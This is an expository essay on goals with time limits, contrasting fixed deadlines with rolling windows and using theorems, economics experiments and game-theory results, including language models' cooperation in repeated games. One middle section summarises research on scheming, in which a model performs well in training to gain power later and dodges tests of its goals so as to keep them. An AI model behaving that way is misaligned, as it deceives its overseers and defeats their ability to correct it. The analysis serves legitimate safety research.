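# Goals with a Fixed Deadline and Goals Covering the Next N Steps: Which Time Limits Stay Consistent

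## Two ways to limit a goal in time

A goal has a time limit if it gives no weight to outcomes after some point. That point can be a fixed date, or it can move forward as time passes. Economists and computer scientists usually treat both as special cases of discounting, which means weighting a benefit by when it arrives. The two forms lead to very different behavior, though they look alike at first.

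Suppose a delivery robot works every day of the week, and on Monday morning its operator tells it either to "maximise deliveries up to Friday" or to "maximise deliveries over the next five days". On Monday both instructions cover Monday to Friday, so the robot would draw up the same plan under either. On Tuesday the Friday instruction covers four days, while the five-day instruction covers Tuesday to Saturday. If the robot spent Friday in the workshop, it would lose ten deliveries that day but make five extra deliveries on each of the following four days. This would be a loss of ten deliveries under the Friday instruction but a net gain of ten under the five-day instruction, which also counts the extra deliveries. By Saturday the Friday instruction has expired, while the five-day instruction covers Saturday to Wednesday.

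This assumes that the robot restarts its count of "the next five days" each morning. An operator might instead mean five days counted once, from Monday, which is the same as "up to Friday". Ordinary English allows both readings, so the two kinds of limit need definitions.

### Steps, weights and three kinds of limit

Let time run in numbered steps. A goal is a rule for ranking plans by the outcomes they lead to. The evaluation time is the step at which the agent does the ranking, as distinct from the steps at which the outcomes occur. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a general form for such rankings. An agent at step k multiplies the reward r(t) at each step t by a weight w(k, t), and adds up the results:

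V(k) = w(k, k)·r(k) + w(k, k+1)·r(k+1) + w(k, k+2)·r(k+2) + …

Here, an agent "cares about" an outcome means only that the outcome's weight is above zero. The sum excludes steps before k because no plan made at step k can change them.

The weight has two indices, t and k, and the two instructions differ in how the weight depends on them. In older models, the weight depended only on the distance between t and k, so "three steps from now" always counted the same. Lattimore and Hutter let the whole set of weights change as the agent ages, which allows a limit tied to a date.

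A fixed deadline at step D gives weight 1 to every step up to and including D and 0 to every later step, regardless of when the goal is evaluated. A rolling window of length N, evaluated at step k, gives weight 1 to steps k to k+N−1 and 0 to everything later, so its last step moves forward by one each time k does. Lattimore and Hutter call these "fixed lifetime" and "constant horizon". A resetting limit, such as "until the end of this episode", gives weight 1 to whatever remains of the current episode and 0 to everything after it, and a new limit begins with the next episode. A monthly sales quota works similarly.

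With a deadline at step 5, a window of five steps and episodes of five steps, these are the steps that count:

| Evaluation time | Fixed deadline | Rolling window | Resetting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Step 2 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 5 |
| Step 5 | 5 only | 5 to 9 | 5 only |
| Step 6 | none | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

Within one episode, the resetting limit is the same as a fixed deadline. They differ when a new episode begins. If an episode ends after step 5, an agent with the resetting limit gives an outcome at step 6 no weight while it is at step 5, then full weight one step later. The rolling window also brings in outcomes that previously had no weight, but only one new step at a time. Under the fixed deadline, no step's weight ever changes. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the fixed deadline therefore keeps an agent's plans consistent and that the rolling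 window does not.

### Four things that are not time limits

Gradual discounting shrinks the weight of later outcomes without ever bringing it to zero. In the usual, geometric form, each step of delay multiplies the weight by a constant γ (gamma) below 1. With γ = 0.99, an outcome 69 steps away counts for half as much as one now. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses this halfway point as the "effective horizon" of geometric discounting, but the name can be confusing because later outcomes still count. An outcome 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so a prize at that distance would outweigh one available today if it were 25,000 times as large. Under a true time limit, a prize beyond the limit has zero weight, however large it is.

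Planning depth is how far ahead an agent looks when it works out the consequences of an act. A chess program that searches eight moves deep aims to win the game, whether or not the win comes within eight moves. It scores the last position it reaches as a substitute for searching further. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to control. Its planner adds up the rewards of the next few steps, then adds an estimate of the long-term value of where the plan leads. In one test environment, with the goal unchanged, a planner looking five steps ahead did far better than one looking a single step ahead. A nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one but reached the same final performance.

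In some tasks, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead can do as well as one that plans all the way to the end. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the "effective planning window" as the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead for its choices to be optimal over the whole task.

One way to distinguish limited planning depth from a time limit is to give the agent credible information about a consequence further ahead than it can plan. The information is a reason for the agent to choose differently if only its planning depth is limited, but not if the consequence falls after its time limit.

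The distinction matters less when a program has no estimate of the value of later steps. Lattimore and Hutter count game programs that search to a fixed depth as users of a constant horizon, and a program that only adds up rewards to that depth does choose exactly as an agent with a rolling window would. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses this kind of limit as a safety design. Its "short time horizon agent" acts indefinitely, but at every step it builds a new model of the future that ends after N steps and takes the best action in that model. The agent never invests in new capabilities that pay off only after N steps, so human overseers can more easily predict what it will do. A mistake in its reward function about the far future also does no immediate harm, and people could exploit its short horizon if they ever had to fight it.

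This is a rolling window by the definition above, because outcomes more than N steps away have no influence on any choice. But the limit comes from how far ahead the planner looks, since the reward function itself contains no time limit. If an engineer lengthened the planning model, the agent would take later outcomes into account even though its reward function hadn't changed.

A limited lifespan determines when an agent stops, but the agent can still care about what happens afterwards, as people do when they write wills. Lifespan and deadline coincide only if everything the agent cares about must reach it while it is running. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that an agent maximising its own total reward over a known lifetime is correct to plan up to the last step and no further. The term "fixed lifetime" conflates lifespan and deadline, because Lattimore and Hutter define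 it by what the agent will not care about and then remark that using it requires knowing the agent's lifetime beforehand.

A similar confusion arises in machine learning. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with simulated robots that practised in short runs. In some experiments, the researchers treated the end of a run as the end of the task and told the agent how much time remained. A hopping robot learned to hurl itself forward in the last moments and fall over, which gained it some distance but would have ruined anything that came next. In others, they treated the end of a run as an interruption and had the algorithm estimate the rewards that would have followed. A hopper that had practised in runs of only 200 steps then kept going for at least a million. Short practice runs therefore need not produce short-term behaviour,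 and much depends on how the algorithm handles the cut-off.

Finally, some goals can be completed. Completion differs from a time limit because it depends on the state of the world rather than on the clock. Once the robot has delivered a particular parcel, it has nothing more to do for the goal "deliver this parcel", except perhaps to make sure the parcel stays delivered. But if the parcel is still in the van after Friday, delivering it on Saturday counts just as much. The goal "maximise deliveries up to Friday" expires at its deadline, even though the robot can never complete it.

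### A payout that grows with waiting

An example adapted from Lattimore and Hutter can be used to compare the two limits. An agent can take a payout once. If it does so at step t, it receives t/(t+1) at that step and nothing at any other step. The payout is therefore 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 0.9 at step 9 and 0.99 at step 99. An agent that never takes the payout receives 0.

Waiting from step t to step t+1 adds 1/((t+1)(t+2)) to the payout. The next step always pays slightly more, so no step is the best one at which to take the payout. But the gains shrink quickly. The first wait adds 1/6, the second 1/12, and the hundredth less than a ten-thousandth. An agent that takes the payout immediately gets half of the limit that the payout approaches with longer waits, and the only really bad result is to end up with nothing.

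### Why the question arises for AI

People already give AI systems goals with deadlines. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has AI agents run a simulated business and instructs them to maximise its cash balance over a set period, 500 days in the standard version and 50 in a shortened one. But such an instruction does not determine what, if anything, a model cares about apart from the instruction, and to find that out one has to look at the model's training.

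Training sets a model's numerical parameters. The model acts, a scoring procedure assigns a reward or a penalty, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have scored better. Nobody writes a table of weights into the model. If the model ends up with a goal, both the goal and how far ahead in time it reaches are whatever the adjustments happened to produce.

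*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains why that reach matters. Carlsmith defines scheming as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AIs. A schemer must understand that it is in training, expect good performance to bring power, and have a beyond-episode goal, meaning one that gives weight to outcomes after the training episode ends. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time on varied, long tasks. A model that gave no weight to anything after the episode would lack the last requirement, but it could still be dangerous in other ways, for instance by cheating for reward within a long episode.

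Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time within which the consequences of a model's actions directly affect how training rewards or penalises it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can be longer than six months, because training never adjusts the model in response to consequences more than six months after an action. An episode may well be much shorter. For example, if the score depends only on the gold coins a model collects in the ten minutes after it acts, the episode is ten minutes long.

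Developers often use "episode" more loosely, for any natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith warns that such a unit may not match how far ahead the training signal reaches. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day really is a separate episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a basic method that reinforces whatever earned reward that day did teach this. Another method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned. It sometimes led agents to give the points away almost 90% of the time, which showed that the days were not really separate episodes even though the researchers had set the method to ignore later days.

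Carlsmith concedes that the definition also leaves some cases hard to classify. Suppose overseers reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise a company's profits in ten years. If their judgement is good, the model that scores best may be one that aims at profits in ten years. Carlsmith still classes that as a beyond-episode goal, because training depends only on people's guesses about the profits and not on the profits themselves.

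Carlsmith sets out an argument that training on ten-minute tasks could make a model care about what happens later, because goals do not come with time limits by default. Making a model indifferent to everything after some point takes extra work, which developers may not know how to do and may not want to do. A model that learns to solve the maths problems it receives might acquire the goal "solve this problem". Even if it gets only five minutes per problem, an unsolved problem may still matter to it in the sixth. Likewise, a model with the goal "get gold coins over all time" earns as much reward as one with the goal "get gold coins in this episode", as long as it knows of no other episodes or cannot trade coins now for coins later.

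Carlsmith replies that training penalises concern for what happens after the episode whenever that concern lowers reward within it. For example, the maths model might spend its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem some time in the next century, because it calculates that this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. It would get a poor score, and gradient descent would adjust it away from whatever produced the letter. Developers can also test for such concern by offering the model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and penalising it when it accepts.

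The strength of the reply depends on how often such conflicts occur. Training does not penalize a concern for the future that never reduces reward, so the default argument still holds exactly where the two goals recommend the same actions. The deliberate test also becomes weaker once a model can detect that it is in training. A model whose goal is to collect coins over all time could then turn down the offer so that it keeps its goal and collects more coins after training. However, the default argument shows only that an unlimited goal is compatible with good scores, not that training tends to produce one.

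Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, made a similar reply in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Shah argued that developers will train models by trial and error over "a week or a month at most", not over year-long stretches. The default prediction should then be that a model grabs reward within that time, and ambitions as large as taking over the world would need a much longer horizon. Shah still thought longer-term goals were possible, because deceptive habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

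Suppose Shah is right about the default, and a model comes out of training caring only about the next week or so. That phrase is as ambiguous as the operator's "next five days". It could mean the week ending on a fixed date, the seven days after whatever moment the model is in, or the rest of the current task. These may be the same days when a task starts, but they differ once the model is deployed, with one task following another and no one to end the run. By then other people may be able to exploit any inconsistency in its plans, and the model may be able to change its own goals or have occasion to reflect on them. Further training may also change them. If a trained goal did have a time limit, which kind would last?

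## When preferences stay consistent as time passes

On Monday, the robot told to "maximise deliveries over the next five days" should plan to skip Friday's workshop visit. The visit would lose ten deliveries on Friday and add five a day from Saturday, but the five days end on Friday, so only the loss counts. On Tuesday the five days include Saturday, which cuts the net loss to five. On Wednesday they include Sunday too, and the visit breaks even. By Thursday they include three days of extra deliveries, and the visit comes out five ahead. The robot now prefers a plan it rejected three days earlier, although it has learned nothing new and the wording of its instruction hasn't changed. Under the Friday instruction, the visit is a loss whichever day the robot does the calculation.

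Preferences are time-consistent if they never change merely because the evaluation time has moved on. A robot that changes its route because a road has closed can still have time-consistent preferences, since it may have planned all along to take another route if that happened. For goals that add up weighted rewards, there is an exact test for which time limits lead to changes like Thursday's.

### The rescaling rule

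Lattimore and Hutter allow a different list of weights w(k, t) for each evaluation time k, and these lists need not agree. If outcomes are uncertain, a plan's value is the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

The agent chooses between policies. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions, rewards and observations, so it already includes the planned response to a closed road. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define weights as time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the same policies are best for the remaining choices no matter which evaluation time's weights are used. The weights are therefore inconsistent if the best policies differ in even one environment, including one the agent never encounters.

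Their main theorem is that weights are time-consistent exactly when, for each step k, there is a number α(k) above zero such that

w(k, t) = α(k) · w(1, t) for every step t from k onwards.

As time passes, the agent may multiply all its remaining weights by the same number, but it must not change the ratios between them.

In one half of the proof, every remaining weight is multiplied by the same positive factor. This multiplies the value of every plan from step k on by that factor, so the order of the plans stays the same.

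The other half shows that any other change in the weights makes the agent change its mind in at least one situation. Suppose first that some future step t has a positive weight on the list for step 1 and a weight of zero on the list for step k, and that the agent can choose between a prize at step t and nothing. The prize is the only best choice under the step 1 weights, but both choices are equally good under the step k weights, so the sets of best policies differ. The same happens if the zero is on the other list. Consistent lists must therefore give positive weight to the same future steps.

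Now suppose that both lists give weight to two future steps, but in different ratios. At step 1, the later of the two counts 0.5 times as much as the earlier, and at step k it counts 0.9 times as much. The agent can choose a prize of 0.7 at the earlier step or a prize of 1 at the later one. It prefers the earlier prize at step 1, because 0.7 is more than 0.5, but the later prize at step k, because 0.7 is less than 0.9. Whenever two ratios differ, setting the earlier prize halfway between them produces a reversal like this. For preferences to stay consistent, the ratios must therefore match for every pair of steps, so one list must be a multiple of the other.

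A fixed deadline passes the test because no step's weight changes, so the factor is always 1. After the deadline, all remaining weights are zero in both the original list and the new one, so the rule still holds.

Preferences do not stay consistent under a rolling window of N steps. Step N+1 has a weight of zero at step 1 and a weight of one at step 2, and multiplying by a factor cannot turn zero into one. A limit that resets with each episode keeps preferences consistent within an episode, but not when a new one begins, for the same reason.

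Many weightings other than a fixed deadline also keep preferences consistent. An agent can start with any list of weights, attach them to dates, and stay consistent by keeping them. In a discrete-step version of an example from Drouhin (2019), *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, the agent at step k gives step t the weight k/t. At step 1, the weights for steps 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, a steep fall at first and a gentler one later. Psychologists call this shape hyperbolic and often blame it for broken plans. This agent never overturns a plan, though, because k/t is k times 1/t, so each list is a multiple of the first. It also grows more patient with age. Drouhin proves a version of the rescaling rule for continuous time and credits the economist Burness with an earlier result of this kind from 1976.

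### When only the delay matters

The American economist Robert Strotz started this line of work in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He distinguished two reasons for giving special weight to a glass of champagne next 26 September. The date might be the drinker's birthday, or it might be a certain distance in the future. The weight stays the same as the day approaches if only the birthday matters, but it may rise if distance matters. Strotz then asked which distance-based weights would lead people to carry out their own plans.

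The rescaling rule gives the answer in a few lines. Write f(0) for the weight of the present step, f(1) for the weight of a step one away, and so on. At step 1, steps 2, 3 and 4 have the weights f(1), f(2) and f(3). At step 2, the same steps have the weights f(0), f(1) and f(2). Consistency requires the second list to be a multiple of the first, so for some number α:

f(0) = α·f(1), f(1) = α·f(2), f(2) = α·f(3), …

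Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by α. Writing γ for 1/α gives f(d) = f(0)·γ^d, which is geometric discounting. Equal weights for all time are the special case γ = 1. A rolling window of two or more steps does not have this form, because its weights are equal within the window and zero after it.

Strotz also gave an example in calendar years, in which a person decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. The person will keep to that decision in 1957 if the two years still have the same relative weight. They were one and two years away in 1956, and are zero and one year away in 1957. For that to hold, the weight must fall by the same proportion from "now" to "next year" as from "next year" to "the year after".

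Both kinds of time limit appear in Strotz's paper. The consumer in the main model plans up to a fixed final date and has only "idle curiosity" about what happens thousands of years later. This fixed deadline does not change the result. In a footnote, Strotz takes up another economist's suggestion that the horizon should move forward with the present, and describes weights that are zero beyond a certain distance into the future. Such weights create a rolling window, which Strotz's condition for consistency excludes.

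Economists often summarise this as "only exponential discounting is time-consistent", where exponential discounting is the continuous form of geometric discounting. Drouhin points out that this is true only if weights depend only on delay. It doesn't apply to a goal with a fixed deadline, because the weights then depend on the date.

### Three ways to shift a choice

The difference between dates and distances can be made more precise without any weights. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, considers an agent that ranks single payments, each with a date, and may rank them differently at different evaluation times. Halevy defines three properties, and each says that one kind of shift leaves the ranking unchanged:

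- **Stationarity:** the evaluation time stays where it is, and both payments move by the same number of steps.
- **Time invariance:** the evaluation time and both payments all move together.
- **Time consistency:** the payments keep their dates, and only the evaluation time moves.

Any two of these properties imply the third, because any two of the shifts combine to make the third. Suppose an agent's preferences are stationary and time-invariant. If we move the evaluation time and both payments one step later, the ranking stays the same by invariance. If we then move only the payments back to their original dates, the ranking stays the same by stationarity. Overall, only the evaluation time has moved, so the preferences are time-consistent.

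The other two cases work the same way. Consistency and stationarity imply invariance, because one can move the evaluation time first and then the payments. Consistency and invariance imply stationarity, because one can move both together and then move the evaluation time back.

A small example shows the properties of each time limit. Two agents can each choose a payment of 9 at one step or 10 at the next. One agent has a rolling window of three steps, and the other has a fixed deadline at step 3. The table shows which payment each agent prefers.

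| Evaluation time | Options | Rolling window, N = 3 | Fixed deadline, D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 9 at step 2 or 10 at step 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Step 1 | 9 at step 3 or 10 at step 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Step 2 | 9 at step 3 or 10 at step 4 | 10 | 9 |

From the first row to the second, only the payments move. Both agents switch from 10 to 9 because the larger payment now falls after the limit, so neither is stationary. From the second row to the third, only the evaluation time moves. The agent with the window switches back to 10, so its preferences are not consistent, while the agent with the deadline stays with 9. From the first row to the third, the payments and the evaluation time both move by one step. The agent with the window chooses 10 in both rows, while the agent with the deadline switches from 10 to 9.

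No goal with a hard cut-off can be stationary, whatever its length. The agent prefers a prize at the last step that counts to no prize, but if the prize is delayed by one step, the agent no longer cares whether it gets it. Since invariance and consistency together would imply stationarity, a goal with a hard cut-off must lack at least one of them. The rolling window has invariance but lacks consistency, while the fixed deadline has consistency but lacks invariance. A resetting limit has neither property in full. Its preferences repeat from one episode to the next, but the remaining time shrinks with each step within an episode.

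No hard time limit can both treat every evaluation time alike and never lead the agent to revise a plan without new information. Geometric discounting does both, but only because it has no cut-off.

The first two rows of the table show that the two agents give the same answer at step 1, so we can only tell them apart by asking again later. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender raises the same problem with decades of experiments on human patience. Many people would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but $120 in a year and a week over $100 in a year. They answer both questions at the same time, so they haven't yet changed their minds, though researchers often treat this pattern as inconsistency. Their answers violate stationarity, but we can only conclude that they will reverse their choice in a year if we also assume invariance.

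That assumption often fails. Halevy had students choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later. They made this choice for payments starting that day and for payments starting in four weeks, then chose again four weeks later. More than half were time-consistent, but only about three-quarters of the consistent students had stationary preferences. About half of those who changed their minds also had stationary preferences, so a test at a single date would have missed their inconsistency.

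### A window of one step

Every rolling window is inconsistent under the rescaling rule, but with the shortest window, N = 1, the agent never switches from preferring one option to preferring the other. It cares only about the present step, so at step 1 it is indifferent between 9 at step 3 and 10 at step 4. At step 3 it takes the 9, having formed a preference it didn't have before.

Whether this counts as inconsistency depends on the definition. In their 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter compared one best policy for each evaluation time and allowed any rule for breaking ties. Under that definition, an agent with a one-step window could look consistent or inconsistent depending on how it broke ties. The 2013 definition compares the whole sets of best policies. Those sets change, because policies that tied for best at step 1 no longer tie at step 3, so the agent is inconsistent. But judged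 from step 1, the agent loses nothing by being inconsistent, because all policies with the best first action were equally good.

An agent's preferences can strictly reverse only if its window is at least two steps long. With a two-step window, an agent at step 1 counts rewards at steps 1 and 2, so it prefers a reward of 9 at step 2 to a reward of 10 at step 3. At step 2, the window also covers step 3, and the agent prefers the 10.

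A resetting limit resembles the one-step window in this respect, however long its episodes are. When a new episode begins, everything the agent cared about before is in the past, and its earlier self was indifferent to every choice now open. The agent might ruin the next episode for a tiny gain at the end of the current one, and would then have reason to regret it. But it would not overturn a plan it had earlier preferred, so its inconsistency is much milder than that of a window that moves forward one step at a time.

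### Wine today and wine in ten days

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz challenges the assumptions behind Halevy's result in *Time consistency and stationarity* (2017). He imagines someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. This person had no wine yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and will certainly have some in nine days. It seems reasonable for them to want wine today but no wine in ten days.

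These preferences are not stationary, since a delay of ten days reverses them. Yet the person's earlier and later selves do not conflict. When the tenth day comes, the person still prefers to go without wine. The preferences are also not invariant, because the person wants wine "now" on the first day but not on the tenth. Their underlying taste for wine stays the same, and only their drinking on the previous day differs.

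The example does not refute Halevy's proof, which allows stationarity and invariance to fail together. Schwarz objects to a common reading of invariance as merely the condition that the agent's basic preferences stay the same. One can rank "wine on day 10" against "no wine on day 10" without mentioning the surrounding days only if each day's value is independent of the others. Halevy says in a footnote that the paper makes no such assumption, but Schwarz thinks the footnote is wrong. If invariance required the same ranking only when the surrounding days were also the same, invariance and consistency would no longer imply stationarity.

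Part of the dispute disappears if the agent ranks whole streams of outcomes instead of single ones. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, restate the three properties for rankings of streams that can depend on everything that has happened so far. Any two properties still imply the third, but Millner and Heal note that invariance now rules out any influence of the past on how the agent ranks its possible futures. The wine drinker violates invariance here too, because yesterday's glass affects today's choice. Schwarz is therefore right that invariance requires more than stable tastes.

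Much of the wine example also fits into a weighted sum. Lattimore and Hutter let the reward at a step depend on the whole history before it. In one of their examples, a diner prefers pizza to Chinese food but enjoys either less on the second night in a row. Similarly, a glass of wine could bring a high reward after a dry day and a low one after a day with wine. The weights would apply to those rewards, and the rescaling rule would work as before. But the rule still assumes that a plan's value is a sum over steps, so it doesn't apply to a goal that depends on the pattern of a whole week in a way no such sum can capture.

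The conclusion about hard cut-offs needs less than this. It relies on moving a single prize from just before the limit to just after it, in a world where nothing else happens. The surrounding days are empty in both cases, so, unlike in the wine example, they cannot explain why the agent stops caring.

An agent with a fixed deadline can also stay consistent without adding up rewards. Suppose it ranks complete histories up to Friday by any fixed standard, such as how evenly the deliveries are spread over the week. On Wednesday it can still apply that standard to the whole week, with Monday and Tuesday settled. If no surprises occur, the complete week that ranked best on Monday is still the best one available on Wednesday. The agent must remember the start of the week, because applying the standard only to the remaining days might favour a different plan.

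### When the cut-off is far away

The theorem classifies weights as either consistent or inconsistent, with no degrees of inconsistency. An engineer might give a program geometric discounting and then, to save computing time, have it ignore everything more than 1,000 steps ahead. The program is then inconsistent under the rescaling rule, because a new step enters its calculation each time the clock advances, but this probably matters little.

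Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as regret, which is the difference between two values, both calculated with the agent's weights at step 1. The first is the value of the best policy at step 1. The second is the value of the agent's behavior when it chooses again at every step, using the weights it has at that step.

They prove that regret cannot exceed the total change in the weights. The change from one evaluation time to the next is the sum of the differences between the two lists of weights over all remaining steps. The total is the sum of these changes up to the point at which the agent at step 1 has nothing further to gain. The bound holds because rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so each time the agent moves to a new list, its loss as measured by the old list is at most the difference between the two.

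If the weights are consistent except for a cut-off N steps ahead, each move changes the goal only by adding one new step. The regret is therefore at most the total weight that the original list gave to roughly the first N steps after the first cut-off. Under geometric discounting, that total is about γ^N times the weight inside the window.

With γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the steps beyond the cut-off hold only about 0.004% of the total weight, and the regret is at most about 0.004% of the weight inside the window. If the present step has weight 1, the weights sum to 100 and the regret is at most about 0.004, which is less than half a percent of one full reward received now. The program's preferences are inconsistent, but it can lose almost no reward as a result.

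Discounting provides the protection, because it leaves the steps beyond the cut-off with almost no weight. With the same factor and a cut-off 69 steps ahead, the bound rises to about half of the weight inside the window, and with a cut-off ten steps ahead it rises to about 90%. These are upper limits, and the actual loss would be smaller in most environments. But Lattimore and Hutter construct a case, with a different set of changing weights, in which the regret comes very close to the bound.

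The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a rolling window without discounting. Each step that enters the window has the full weight of 1, and N steps enter before the first plan ends, so the bound is N. That is also the most any plan could be worth to the agent at step 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent losing everything it had planned to gain.

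## Goals with a fixed deadline

In the payout example, an agent with a fixed deadline at step 10 waits for nine steps and takes 10/11 at the tenth. This follows from working backwards. At step 10, the agent takes the payout because any later payout has no value to it. At step 9, it can have 9/10 now or 10/11 one step later, so it waits, and it waits at every earlier step for the same reason. An agent that makes its whole plan at step 1 chooses the same policy and never has a reason to change it.

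Researchers sometimes adopt a fixed deadline just to get this consistency. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, compare theories of how an agent should choose when its actions are also evidence about the world. They give the agent a lifetime of m steps and assume that it does not care what happens afterwards ("presumably the agent is then retired"). The fixed lifetime also keeps the sum of rewards finite.

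The drawback of a fixed deadline, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, is that someone must know the date beforehand. Often nobody does. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* observes that how long people keep an agent running depends on how good its results are. The choice of date also affects what the agent does. With a deadline at step 2 it takes 2/3, and with a deadline at step 99 it waits for 0.99. The agent with the later deadline gets nothing if the operator scraps it at step 50.

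### As the deadline approaches

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats a deadline as part of the agent's utility function, not its environment. The world need not change when the deadline passes, and the agent's earlier actions continue to have effects.

Suppose the delivery robot with the Friday deadline can choose which day to visit the workshop. The visit still loses the robot ten deliveries and then adds five a day. By Friday, a Monday visit gains ten deliveries overall, a Tuesday visit gains five, a Wednesday visit breaks even, and any later visit is a loss. The robot therefore goes on Monday if it can, and doesn't go at all if the workshop is closed until Thursday. It can work all of this out on Monday, so it is still following the same plan when it values maintenance less later in the week. It also has no reason to have any battery charge, tyre tread or customer goodwill left on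 Friday night if using them up would bring one more delivery.

Pardo and colleagues built small test tasks that show such end effects. In one, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap it can't leave. The jump gives a reward of 1, but each step in the trap gives −1. The total is therefore 1 if the agent jumps at the last step and 0 if it jumps one step earlier. An agent that receives the remaining time as input learns to stay put until the last step and then jump. Without that input, the best it can do is never jump.

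Another task rewards an agent for driving a car to an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of a crash. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better, because a crash is no worse for the agent than still being in the queue when time runs out. With two steps left, waiting once and then overtaking only if necessary is better, because it succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking immediately. The agent therefore takes more risks near the end, although its attitude to crashes hasn't changed.

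An operator can reduce these effects by including the state at the deadline in the score, for instance the battery charge on Friday evening. This protects only what the operator thinks to list. The agent will accept any loss of other things after the deadline in exchange for a higher score. If a stranger offers the robot one extra delivery on Friday in return for access to the warehouse on Saturday, the robot scores higher by agreeing, however much the stranger plans to take.

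### Cooperation with a known last round

A known end can also undermine cooperation before it arrives. Suppose two robots share a loading bay, and each morning each robot either keeps to its own half or blocks the other. If neither blocks, each makes three extra deliveries that day. If both block, each makes one. If only one blocks, it makes five and the other makes none. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each robot makes more deliveries by blocking, whatever the other does, but both make more if neither blocks than if both do.

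With no known end date, each robot could deter the other from blocking by threatening to block every day from then on. If both have a Friday deadline and know it, no later day remains on which to carry out that threat, so both block on Friday. Cooperating on Thursday therefore can't gain either robot anything on Friday, so both block on Thursday too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to Monday. Over the week, each robot makes 5 extra deliveries instead of 15. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) notes that defecting, which here means blocking, in every round is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could do better by choosing differently at any point, given the other's strategy.

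Besides a deadline, this argument requires each player to be rational, to expect the other to be rational, and to go on expecting it whatever happens. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) discusses critics who object that after several rounds of cooperation, which the argument had ruled out, a player might reasonably doubt that the other will defect at the end. According to the paper, the argument still works if the players would remain rational, and keep expecting rationality, even after moves that rational players never make. But this has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a 1982 result that in a long enough game, doubt about the other player's rationality can make it rational to cooperate, provided the payoffs meet some simple conditions.

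*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) obtains cooperation in another way. Each player's strategy is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on, and the player follows it with the same probability at every point in the game. A slightly unreliable player is therefore about equally likely to break from the strategy in any remaining round, and on average loses half of the remaining rounds to punishment. With the loading bay's payoffs, full cooperation is stable if the game lasts at least three rounds. But a robot that knows which day it is can cooperate all week and block only on Friday, the last day, and this solution concept excludes that option.

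In experiments with the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, people often cooperate, although backward induction predicts that they never will. Cooperation starts higher in longer games and falls as the end approaches. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that the details of the game strongly affect how much people cooperate at first.

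Language models vary even more. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round games with the same payoffs and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Gemini's pattern fits only the first step of the backward argument, since the full argument implies defecting from the start. A last round changes a player's choices only if the player knows about it. When *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) hid the end of a 15-round game, average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout.

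### After the deadline has passed

Once step D is over, every plan has a value of zero, so the agent has no preference between them. Lattimore and Hutter's definitions don't cover this case, because they require at least one present or future step to have a positive weight. The agent might stop, continue as before, or do something harmful, depending on how its program breaks ties.

A designer who wants the agent to stop must therefore give it a reason that counts before the deadline has passed. One option is a large penalty at step D if the agent is still running. Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 10 in total, and the penalty is 1,000. Any plan with more than a 1% chance of leaving it running then has a negative expected value. A plan that is certain to shut it down in time is worth at least 0, so an agent with such a plan available will not accept more than a 1% chance of still running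 at step D.

### Whether the agent would keep its deadline

An agent that can rewrite its own goal could move its deadline, but it does best to keep it, because it judges the change by its current goal. If at step 3 the agent in the payout example moved its deadline from step 10 to step 15, it would wait until step 15 and take 15/16. Its current goal gives step 15 no weight, so by that goal it would lose the entire 10/11. Moving the deadline to step 5 instead would make it settle for 5/6, a loss of about 0.08.

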